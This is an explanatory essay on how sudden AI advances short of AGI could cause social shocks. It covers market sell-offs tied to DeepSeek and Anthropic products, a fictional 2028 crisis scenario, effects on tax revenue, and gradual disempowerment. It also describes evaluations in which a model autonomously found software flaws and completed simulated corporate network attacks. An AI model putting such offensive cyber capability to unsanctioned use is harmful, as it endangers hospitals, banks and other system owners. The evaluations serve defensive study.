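# Social Shocks from Sudden AI Advances before AGI

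## What a social shock from AI before AGI would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) could badly disrupt a society while still well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. A system that found software flaws much faster than engineers could fix them would threaten banks and hospitals even if it could not run a shop or argue a lawsuit. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) recommend the term "transformative AI" and argue that advanced systems could have very large effects on society without human-level cognition. They draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, which have few uses in the economy but changed warfare and relations between states.

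Researchers disagree about where AGI begins and how near it is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of fields. They attribute part of the disagreement over dates to forecasters predicting different things, such as a technical capability, its use in workplaces, or the transformation of a whole society. A social shock can happen before any of these is complete.

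### Jumps, shocks and fractures

A capability jump is a short period in which AI becomes able to do something important that it could not reliably do before. Reliability matters because a model that breaks into a network once in fifty attempts is a much smaller problem than one that succeeds nine times in ten. A social shock is a sudden change that people and institutions cannot fully adjust to in the time available.

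A sudden AI advance and a social shock can each occur without the other. A company may keep a new capability inside its laboratory, so that nobody outside has to adjust to it. People may also react to a danger that does not exist. For example, depositors who wrongly believe their bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses this old example from sociology to argue that the response to AI will depend on what people believe it is as well as on what it does. He defines a "social singularity" as an abrupt social change caused by the mere expectation of a technological threshold.

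Whether a change is a shock depends on its speed. *We Can Choose Not to Let AI Destroy Us*, published in The Bulwark in February 2026, applies to AI the lesson from ecology that complex systems adapt well to slow change but are vulnerable to rapid change. The writer would not worry if AI displaced many white-collar workers over twenty years, since new industries would have time to form, but worries a good deal about the same displacement over five or ten. Workers are also customers, so each firm that saves money by cutting staff reduces other firms' sales. What counts as sudden varies with the institution. Five years is a short time for a university whose degrees take four, while a security team may have only days to repair a flaw.

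Social cohesion is people's trust in one another and in common institutions, and their willingness to cooperate with them. It helps in an emergency because people who trust a water company's warning will boil their water, and those who trust their neighbours to leave something on the shelves have less reason to hoard. A shock may weaken cohesion, although people can also draw together in a crisis.

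Governance fracture is a state in which authorities contradict one another, lose compliance, or act outside their normal legal limits. An observer could look for three signs:

- Conflicting official accounts or rules: one agency orders hospitals to disconnect a system while another orders them to keep it running.
- Loss of compliance: firms, local governments or citizens openly ignore instructions that they would ordinarily follow.
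- Emergency action outside normal limits: a government seizes equipment, shuts a network or detains people without the legal authority that it would usually need.

Mild versions of these signs appear in ordinary politics. Courts overrule ministers, drivers speed, and many constitutions provide emergency powers that a government can use lawfully without any fracture. The signs therefore have to be judged against what is usual in that country, and they are stronger evidence when several appear together.

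### Slow erosion and sudden shock

Much of the literature on AI and human extinction imagines a single catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a second, "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, until a modest further disturbance causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Researchers usually discuss these harms under ethics, and they include manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and the displacement of workers. Kasirzadeh claims that they compound. For example, disinformation that leads the public to distrust officials would make a later cyberattack harder to manage. A social shock might therefore be one of the disruptions that weaken a society, or the sudden event that finally triggers its collapse. Kasirzadeh does not specify the threshold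 at which fragility becomes critical, so it is hard to tell whether repeated disruptions have brought a society close to collapse or made it more resilient.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state "without necessarily any acute jumps in capabilities". It argues that these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because the systems depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, income would no longer go mainly to them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Firms that held back from using AI would lose to competitors that adopted it.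 If output kept growing, the usual economic figures would look healthy while people lost the power to direct the economy. A social shock is something that many people notice at once, but this loss of influence could happen without making the news on any particular day.

Jedlička objects that in both accounts, feedback only makes matters worse and hardly anyone organises to slow or reverse society's slide towards catastrophe. If this is right, gradual change is unlikely to stay smooth, and pressure that has built up for years could break out in a few weeks of conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion against it. The disagreement is about whether people would organise while they still had leverage.

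### Whether an expected attack can be a black swan

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes on risk, set three criteria for a "black swan" in his 2007 book of that name. The event lies outside regular expectations, it has an extreme effect, and people afterward find explanations that make it look predictable.

Suppose criminals use AI to find and exploit software flaws at hundreds of hospitals and payment firms over one weekend, and people inside AI companies and security agencies have been expecting something of the sort. The effect could well be extreme if hospitals turn ambulances away and shops cannot take cards for a week, and people would explain the attack within days. But it would not be a black swan for the insiders, because they expected it. It may be one for a shopkeeper who had never heard of the danger. Taleb allows for this difference between observers. In his example, people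 feed a turkey every day until they kill it, which is a complete surprise to the turkey but not to the butcher.

Even the insiders would be expecting a kind of event without knowing its date, its target or how far the damage would spread. The Hindustan Times column *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils of creating a world more complex than we need* cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument, in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, that a grave failure is only a matter of time when the parts of a system depend closely on one another and can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Experts could accept this argument and expect a break-in, yet all be surprised by its consequences because they didn't know that a payment firm and an ambulance dispatcher relied on the same supplier.

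*How a French philosopher's warnings about speed and power describe today's AI race* describes Paul Virilio's view that every invention brings its own accident, so whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. He held that people could anticipate such failures by collecting and comparing them. Instead, in his view, societies treat each disaster as a one-off, grieve and forget, and the next technology's accident surprises them again. An official who calls an attack a black swan is suggesting that nobody could have prepared for it, and a record of ignored warnings would undermine that defence against blame.

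### Absorptive capacity and the long backlog

Preparation depends partly on how much trouble institutions can handle at once. In their essay *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) treat every major technology as the source of a shock. Each one widens the range of what people can do. Destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones, because breaking things is easier than building them, so much of the trouble comes early. Laws, cultural norms and treaties then contain the harmful uses and steer the technology towards better ones. The essay's main example is nuclear technology. The bombs came in 1945, civilian electricity followed about a decade later, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Gabe and Shimi believe societies have become worse at containing and steering technologies over the last few decades, partly because technologies arrive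 faster and partly because institutions have weakened and grown rigid.

Some of this is more convincing than the rest. The bomb came first partly because governments at war were paying for the research, a reason particular to the 1940s. Gabe and Shimi also appeal to thermodynamics, which explains why an egg is easier to break than to mend but does little to explain their claim that destructive ideologies spread more easily than meaningful ideas. Their curves, of travel times and building heights for example, measure the pace of technology, so they would need separate evidence that institutions are declining. The essay is still useful for its main idea, which is that institutions have an absorptive capacity, the rate at which they can deal with the new problems a technology creates, and that problems can arrive faster than that.

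In a hypothetical example, a regulator can solve 10 problems a month and normally receives 8. After a jump in AI capability, it receives 25 a month for four months. It falls behind by 15 each month and ends up with a backlog of 60. When the flow drops back to 8, the regulator can solve only 2 old problems a month, so clearing the backlog takes 30 months. If it handles problems in the order they arrive, one that arrives when the backlog is at its peak waits six months.

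More generally, let the institution solve *c* problems a month, receive *n* in normal times, and receive *s* during a surge that lasts *d* months. The months needed to clear the backlog are then

*T* = *d*(*s* − *c*) ÷ (*c* − *n*).

The denominator is the institution's spare capacity in ordinary times, and small differences in it have large effects. The table keeps the backlog at 60 and changes only what happens after the surge.

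| After the surge | Spare capacity per month | Months to clear 60 problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| As in the example: 8 arrive, 10 solved | 2 | 30 |
| Lighter load: 5 arrive, 10 solved | 5 | 12 |
| Heavier load: 9 arrive, 10 solved | 1 | 60 |
| New staff: 8 arrive, 14 solved | 6 | 10 |
| Lasting increase: 10 arrive, 10 solved | 0 | never |

An office that has cut its staff to barely enough for ordinary demand will look efficient in quiet years but recover very slowly from a bad one. If a second surge of the same size began a year into the recovery, with 36 problems still waiting, the backlog would rise to 96 and take another four years to clear.

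The example leaves out several factors that would shorten the aftermath. Institutions handle a new kind of fraud faster as they see more cases, and they can hire staff and set trivial matters aside. Sometimes one repair resolves a hundred complaints. Other omitted factors would lengthen the aftermath, since unsolved problems can cause new ones and exhausted staff resign. The flow may also never return to 8, because the capability would still exist after four months. This is most obvious with an open-weight model, which its developer cannot withdraw because anyone can download its parameters. The example also assumes that all problems are the same size, though real ones vary. The arithmetic describes a mechanism and cannot forecast how long an actual recovery would take.

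### The case that institutions will cope

Many people who study technology expect slower and calmer change. STABL's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written by the founders of a new non-profit research organisation, accepts that AI may transform society but argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in capabilities will. It gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, shows a similar gap between ability and use. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are uncertain, since the later one was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey and the wording of a question can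 shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

History gives this view some support. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reviews the printing press, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed each of them into new institutions and norms. Under his proposed test, AI fits the old pattern if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, but a real break becomes more likely if it overwhelms them within months. Both can happen. The invented regulator is overwhelmed within four months and has adapted within three years, but people whose problems waited in its queue would not see those years as a continuation of what came before.

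Whether a change was "eventually" absorbed also depends on who survives to judge it. Makrehchi counts the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed 1492 among the changes that states and markets absorbed. In *Technological progress isn't always good*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) uses the same period as a counterexample. He thinks optimists are right about the vast majority of disputes over technology in the past 250 years, but points out that ships that could cross the Atlantic were simply a disaster for the Inca, whose society did not survive.

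The expectation of slow change goes with a policy of letting AI spread first and then legislating against specific harms as they become apparent. A senior government adviser expressed support for this policy to Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think-tank American Compass. Littlejohn's *Society Is Not Software* rejects it, arguing that institutions are much harder to restore than to break and that the burden of proof should therefore lie with the innovator. Legislators who wait will know which harms are real, but fixing harms as they appear works only while they appear more slowly than they can be fixed.

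The argument from slow diffusion is strongest for benefits that require organisations to change how they work, as with new drugs, and much weaker for harms that need nobody's cooperation. An attacker need not wait for the victim to adopt AI, and investors can sell their shares within minutes of an announcement. STABL allow for such harms, since they want serious reform of institutions and call resilience the most neglected of the defences against AI risks. One can accept nearly all their claims about the pace of transformation and still expect shocks along the way.

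### Five questions for each case

Accounts of a real event tend to mix what happened, what people feared, and scenarios that no one has yet observed. Asking the same five questions about every case helps separate them.

1. What changed technically? The answer may be a new capability, a cheaper version of an old one, or nothing at all.
2. What could the public see? An outage in one's own town is different evidence from a company's description of a model that outsiders cannot use.
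3. Who got the blame? Attribution is the judgement, right or wrong, of who or what caused an event. People often reach it before the evidence is in, and governments may act on it anyway.
4. What did institutions do? Any sign of fracture would show up here, and so would competent work that attracted little attention.
5. What lasted? A new law, a change of habit, a loss of trust or an unfinished queue of problems may outlive the headlines by years, and some alarms leave nothing behind.

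## The share-price falls of January 2025 and February 2026

A share is worth what investors expect its owner to receive in future, so its price can fall by a sixth in one day although the company has lost no customers. A textbook formula shows how little this takes. If a company will pay shareholders *D* next year, the payments then grow at a yearly rate *g* for ever, and investors want a yearly return of *r*, the price is

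*P* = *D* ÷ (*r* − *g*).

With *r* at 9% and *g* at 5%, the share is worth 25 times next year's payment. If investors lower their forecast of long-run growth to 4.2%, it is worth about 20.8 times that payment. The share loses 17% of its value because the forecast fell by less than one percentage point, even though the company itself has not changed.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

Nvidia, the American designer of the chips that most AI developers use, lost $589 billion in market value on Monday 27 January 2025 as its shares fell nearly 17%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, while Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%. Nusca (2025), an editor at Fortune, wrote that Nvidia's loss was the largest by any company in a single day in American history.

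Nearly everyone blamed the January 2025 fall on DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up. A week earlier it had released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1's published results in mathematics and programming were close to those of o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek had also said that the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of the chips. Tom's Hardware summarized the claim as the same performance for an eleventh of the hardware cost.

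DeepSeek had published the training cost in December and R1 on 20 January, so the main facts had been available to investors for at least a week. The main change over the weekend before the fall was publicity, as DeepSeek's free app climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart. The technical advance was real, but attention probably explains the timing of the fall better than new information does.

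Cheap, capable models benefit most people who use AI, but DeepSeek's R1 hurt Nvidia's shareholders by casting doubt on the huge sums that companies were spending on AI infrastructure (Investing.com, *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). If the same work needs an eleventh of the hardware, developers can buy far fewer chips. But lower costs may also lead them to use AI for far more work, and if use grows more than elevenfold, they will need more chips than before. Nobody could know on 27 January which effect would be larger. Nvidia praised R1 as an "excellent AI advancement" and an example of "test time scaling", the practice of using more computing power while a model answers, which itself requires chips.

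The day before the fall, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Both were talking about national rivalry, while shareholders had a narrower worry about oversupply. The headline of AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), published at midday on the Monday, could refer to either concern.

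The crisis was short. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% on the Tuesday, to about 10% below the previous Friday's price, and set a new record in June 2025. Investors who kept their shares had therefore recovered their paper losses within five months, though those who sold on the Monday took a real loss. Companies also kept building data centres. Construction in the United States reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the rate of a year before, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026).

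### The software sell-off

The fall in software shares a year later began with a less impressive technology. On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released plugins for Claude Cowork, a workplace assistant that writes documents and organises files. The plugins let customers adapt Cowork to legal work, finance or marketing. Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15% the following Tuesday, according to *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026). The S&P 500 software and services index lost nearly 4% that day. By Wednesday the index had fallen for six sessions in a row and lost about $830 billion in market value, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (Reuters, 2026).

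On Thursday Anthropic released a model for financial analysis, and shares in financial-services companies also fell, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) reported on 10 February that the loss since 28 January had reached around $1 trillion. Some people called the slump the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the programs that companies rent by subscription.

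Anyone with a subscription could try the plugins, so investors had better evidence than a rumour. But a plugin mostly adapts an existing tool. Investors were frightened to see an AI developer enter its own customers' markets, and share prices fell because software companies might lose sales in later years.

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", based on an idea from the investor Alap Shah. On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the essay had rattled investors. On Tuesday, Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) said the essay had "fueled a scare-trade selloff". On Wednesday, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more cautious, suggesting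 that this was perhaps the first market fall for which a "self-published work of fiction" deserved part of the blame.

Citrini Research's essay cannot have started the slide in software shares, which had lost about $1 trillion before it was published. A chart in *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* shows that the software index dropped sharply between 20 and 24 February. The index then partly recovered after Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the companies whose shares had fallen, including the financial-data suppliers LSEG and FactSet, according to Reuters' *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026). The partnerships did not make the essay's scenario of mass unemployment in 2028 any less likely, but prices rose anyway, so investors were probably watching Anthropic's next product at least as closely as the essay. The fall in the index doesn't show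 how much each of these influences mattered. A better test would compare the companies that the essay named with similar ones it left out.

### From coding agents to a political crisis

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

1. **Software.** With a coding agent, a competent developer can copy the main functions of a mid-sized software product in weeks. Corporate buyers use this to demand discounts, of 30% in one example. Suppliers that charge per user also lose money whenever their customers cut staff, so they cut their own staff and buy AI.
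2. **Office work.** Other employers do the same. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. AI spending keeps rising in the downturn because it is a way of cutting costs.
3. **Fees and commissions.** Shopping agents compare every price and never renew a contract out of habit. This ruins businesses that lived on customers' impatience, from travel booking to food delivery, and threatens the fees on card payments.
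4. **Household spending.** A product manager who earned $180,000 becomes a driver on $45,000, and people like her push down other drivers' pay. Those who still have office jobs save more because they fear they are next. By the second quarter of 2027 the United States is in recession.
5. **Loans.** Software companies default on debts that lenders had granted on the assumption that subscriptions would continue. Some of the money came from life insurers, and regulators now require them to hold more capital against such loans. Markets crash in November 2027.
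6. **Mortgages.** Borrowers with excellent records start to miss payments in cities that depend on technology and finance. House prices in San Francisco fall 11% in a year, and investors begin to doubt a $13 trillion mortgage market.
7. **Government.** Federal receipts fall 12% below forecast just as more people need help. Politicians argue over a tax on AI computing while demonstrators blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

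At the end of Citrini Research's scenario, unemployment is 10.2% and American shares are 38% below their peak. The scenario does not describe a collapse, however. Mortgage arrears are still well below those of 2008, and the government is slow and divided but has not lost control.

### How well the links hold

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a scathing reply. It argued that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments took the idea more seriously and added a scenario named "AI eats all the jobs" to its own list. The scenario was inspired by Citrini Research but used what Aberdeen considered more coherent economics.

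The most familiar objection is that layoffs won't lead to lasting unemployment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think-tank, expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technology, and advises governments to help them retrain (ITIF, 2026). Citrini Research anticipated this objection and concedes that it has been right for two centuries. But it points out that every new job until now needed a person to do it, and that AI keeps improving at the tasks displaced workers would turn to. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will learn the next job faster than people can. The historical record doesn't settle this, because earlier technologies could each do only a few things.

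The claim about spending is weaker as written. Citrini Research use the phrase "ghost GDP" for output that appears in national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Yet somebody bought nearly all of the output that statisticians count. The employer in the example above cuts payroll by $30 million. Half of that money goes to AI suppliers, who buy chips and electricity and pay builders, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Spending falls if the people who receive the money save more of it than the former employees did, which is plausible if they are already rich, but the size of the fall depends on how much more they save. Lower prices would also leave everyone who kept a job with more to spend.

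Citrini Research themselves give the main counter-argument on loans, which is that private lenders mostly use money their investors have committed for seven to ten years, so there are no depositors to panic. In the scenario, the trouble turns into a crash after regulators tighten the rules for life insurers while the losses are happening. Regulators might well do that, but they could also phase the rules in over several years.

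An economy that has invested heavily in AI can also suffer if the technology disappoints investors, though this danger gets less attention than the harm to office workers if AI works too well. In another of Aberdeen Investments' scenarios, which it gave a 15% probability, companies abruptly stop spending on AI, technology shares fall, and defaults on private loans set off an American recession that raises unemployment by two percentage points.

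### Taxes on wages

Job losses could reduce American federal revenue because a large share of it comes from work. RAND's working paper *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025) puts that share at 84%, and Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts it at about three quarters. Bloomberg reported a RAND estimate of 66% for 2024, according to a summary on the Russian news site 72news.ru. The estimates probably differ largely because they treat individual income tax differently, since people pay it on dividends and capital gains as well as on wages. Even at the lowest estimate, federal revenue would be vulnerable to a fall in wages.

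How much revenue the government would lose if profits replaced wages depends on how it taxes those profits. The top federal rate is 37% on wages, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The separate rates slightly understate the tax on profits, because the government can tax the same profit twice. It takes $21 of every $100 in profit from the company, and if a wealthy shareholder receives the remaining $79 as a gain, it takes another $18.80. The total of $39.80 is more than the $37 it takes from $100 of a top earner's wages, before payroll taxes. The government would still lose revenue because much of the profit is never taxed a second time, since retirement accounts and charitable endowments own a good deal of the capital, as Axios noted.

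Economists at the Yale Budget Lab still expect AI to increase tax revenue. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects a rise of up to $216 billion by 2030 if AI brings rapid growth, though a shift of income from labour to capital would limit the gain. ITIF is more optimistic. In its simple model, revenue would fall only if labour's share of national income dropped from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and economic growth would make up the loss a year later.

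In the Citrini scenario, labour's share falls from 56% to 46% in four years, or 2.5 points a year, which is half the rate of ITIF's threshold. This does not refute the scenario, partly because its economy is shrinking and partly because the two analyses compare government revenue with different baselines. ITIF ask whether the government would collect less than the year before, while Citrini Research ask whether it would collect less than planned. A government that has already promised pensions based on a forecast can have trouble paying them even while its revenue is rising.

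RAND's working paper identifies the price of AI as another source of uncertainty. If competition forces companies to sell AI at cost, prices across the economy could fall, and a debt fixed in dollars becomes harder to repay when prices and incomes fall. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, call the nature, timing and size of the changes highly uncertain, so they compare several combinations of growth, inequality and job loss. Shah wants governments to tax windfall gains from AI.

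### The labour market in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the jobs figures showed no sign of a collapse. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and unemployment was 4.1% and had been between 4.1% and 4.3% since March, according to ANI's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). Professional and business services, which include many of the office jobs that Citrini Research had in mind, added 70,000 jobs, compared with an average of 15,000 a month over the previous year. Factories and construction firms had cut jobs in 2025 but added almost 200,000 between them in the first ten months of 2026, helped by the building of data centres for AI.

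The scenario puts the surge in layoffs in the third quarter of 2027, so these figures cannot rule it out. But job openings in the scenario also drop sharply in the autumn of 2026, and they actually rose in September, as the news report *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026) noted.

There are reasons to discount the good news. Brian Bethune, an economist at Boston College, attributed much of the improvement to a jump in federal spending and about $12 billion of election spending. Low unemployment is also a weaker sign of strong demand for workers than it used to be. Some economists believe that, with immigration restrictions and older Americans retiring, the country could add almost no jobs and still keep the unemployment rate steady. Forecasters expected pay to have risen just 3% in the year to November, the smallest rise in nearly six years. According to WPXI's *US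 likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics predicted that job growth would slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027, partly because companies would use more AI.

National averages can also hide losses among the young. Using payroll records, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. A Hindustan Times editorial of May 2026, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, also mentions a shortage of openings for graduates, especially programmers, but finds no evidence that AI had destroyed many jobs overall. Both can be true, because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing existing staff.

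### Whether fear of job loss could cause it

The sociologists William and Dorothy Thomas wrote in 1928 that if people define situations as real, those situations are real in their consequences. Twenty years later Robert Merton named one version of this the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His best-known example, which Jedlička also uses, was the run on a sound bank.

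Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits, $10 million in cash and $95 million in good loans, so it owns $5 million more than it owes. A rumour leads customers to withdraw $40 million. The bank pays out its cash and raises the other $30 million by quickly selling $37.5 million of loans at 80 cents on the dollar. It now holds $57.5 million in loans and owes $60 million, so it is insolvent. Merton observed that people would take the failure as proof that the rumour had been right from the start.

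A run happens this fast because early customers get all their money and late ones may not, so even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound has reason to run if others are running. Deposit insurance removes that reason. Fear of losing one's job works differently, since no worker gains by being the first to stop eating out, but its total effect can still be large. Citrini Research assume that white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending, such as holidays and restaurant meals. If 2% of these workers, spread evenly across pay levels, lost their jobs and gave up all such spending, total discretionary spending would fall by 1.5%. If the other 98% cut theirs by only 2% out of worry, it would fall by almost as much again. Citrini Research put the whole effect at 3% to 4%, which would require either fear among people who still have jobs or layoffs concentrated among the best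 paid.

Investors and managers can reinforce this. In the scenario, boards demand answers from software companies whose shares have fallen 40% to 60%, and the companies respond by cutting staff and buying AI. The fall in share prices, which at first reflected only a forecast of disruption, would then have caused some of that disruption. Employers who expect AI to do a junior analyst's work next year may also leave the post empty now, whether or not the AI turns out to be good enough.

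Other reactions work in the opposite direction. If students avoid programming because they expect no jobs, companies may later run short of programmers and have to pay them more. A central bank can cut interest rates when households become too cautious. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve had room to cut because its rate was 3.75% to 4%, though investors expected it to raise rates because the economy was doing well.

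The belief is widespread but has not come true so far. According to the May leader, seven in ten Americans thought AI would make work harder to find, but less than a third feared for their own jobs. The second figure probably matters more for spending, because people rarely cut back over a threat to someone else's job. It could rise quickly if layoffs reached their own workplace or a neighbour's.

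A political reaction may come long before any recession. The leader compares the danger to the "China shock", in which competition from Chinese imports eliminated perhaps two million American jobs over twelve years and still helped cause a political upheaval. The week the leader appeared, a South Korean presidential adviser suggested paying citizens a dividend from AI companies, and the country's stock market fell 5% before the adviser backtracked.

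## Claude Mythos Preview and the fear of mass software attacks in April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic alarmed finance ministries and central banks with a model that hardly anyone could use, two months after it had frightened investors with plugins that any subscriber could try. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the previous few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

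One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Developers had already fixed both flaws, so Anthropic could discuss them safely. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found. Outsiders therefore could not verify most of the total.

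Anthropic restricted access because the same skill helps attackers and defenders. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and it had not yet built safeguards to reliably block dangerous uses. Project Glasswing was its attempt to give defenders a head start. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, could use the model to search their own systems for flaws, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

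### The simulated network attack

The best outside evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

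In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the newer version would have done this much better on The Last Ones by chance nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good at it. The result on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

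The simulated networks were easier targets than a bank's network. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

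Small improvements have large effects on a long task. Suppose that all 32 steps must succeed, that each is equally hard, and that success at one has no effect on the next. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, its chance of finishing is

*P* = *p*³².

Finishing 3 times in 10 then implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 times in 10 implies about 98.4%. An increase of about two percentage points in the success rate per step therefore doubles the chance of finishing.

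| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

A developer who measures single steps would see gradual progress in the left-hand column, while a bank supervisor who hears only about completed attacks would see almost nothing for years and then attacks succeeding regularly within one or two new models. A rise from 96.3% to 98.4% per step is also larger than it sounds, since it more than halves the number of errors.

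The calculation is an illustration, not AISI's own model, and it fits AISI's other figures badly. By this calculation, failed attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average if each ended at its first error. AISI's average of 22 steps across all attempts implies that the seven failed attempts in April completed an average of nearly 18. The steps therefore probably differ in difficulty, with some of the hardest ones late in the sequence. A model that learned to get past one of those hard steps would improve abruptly, so the completion rates alone cannot show whether the underlying progress was smooth.

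### Whether it was a jump at all

AISI separately tracks progress over time by estimating the length of security task, in hours of an expert's work, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

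AISI did not know whether it was seeing an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure the size of the break well, because only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. He relied on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam.

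AISI and Marcus can both be right. Suppose an index averages 20 skills, each of which normally gains 2 points from one model to the next. If one skill gains 12 points and the rest gain 2, the index rises by 2.5 points instead of 2, which would not look like a break. Epoch's index is more complicated than an average, but a leap in one skill can be just as hard to see in it. The broad index is the better guide to whether AI is close to matching people at most work, but a hospital that runs old software has more reason to look at the security results.

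Marcus also objected to a popular chart from METR, a research non-profit, because it counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. He considers this far too low a bar for dependable work. AISI's trend uses an 80% threshold, so the objection applies less to it. Reliability also matters less to a criminal than to an employer, because an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success. However, failed attempts tend to alert defenders, and AISI's simulation did not include this effect.

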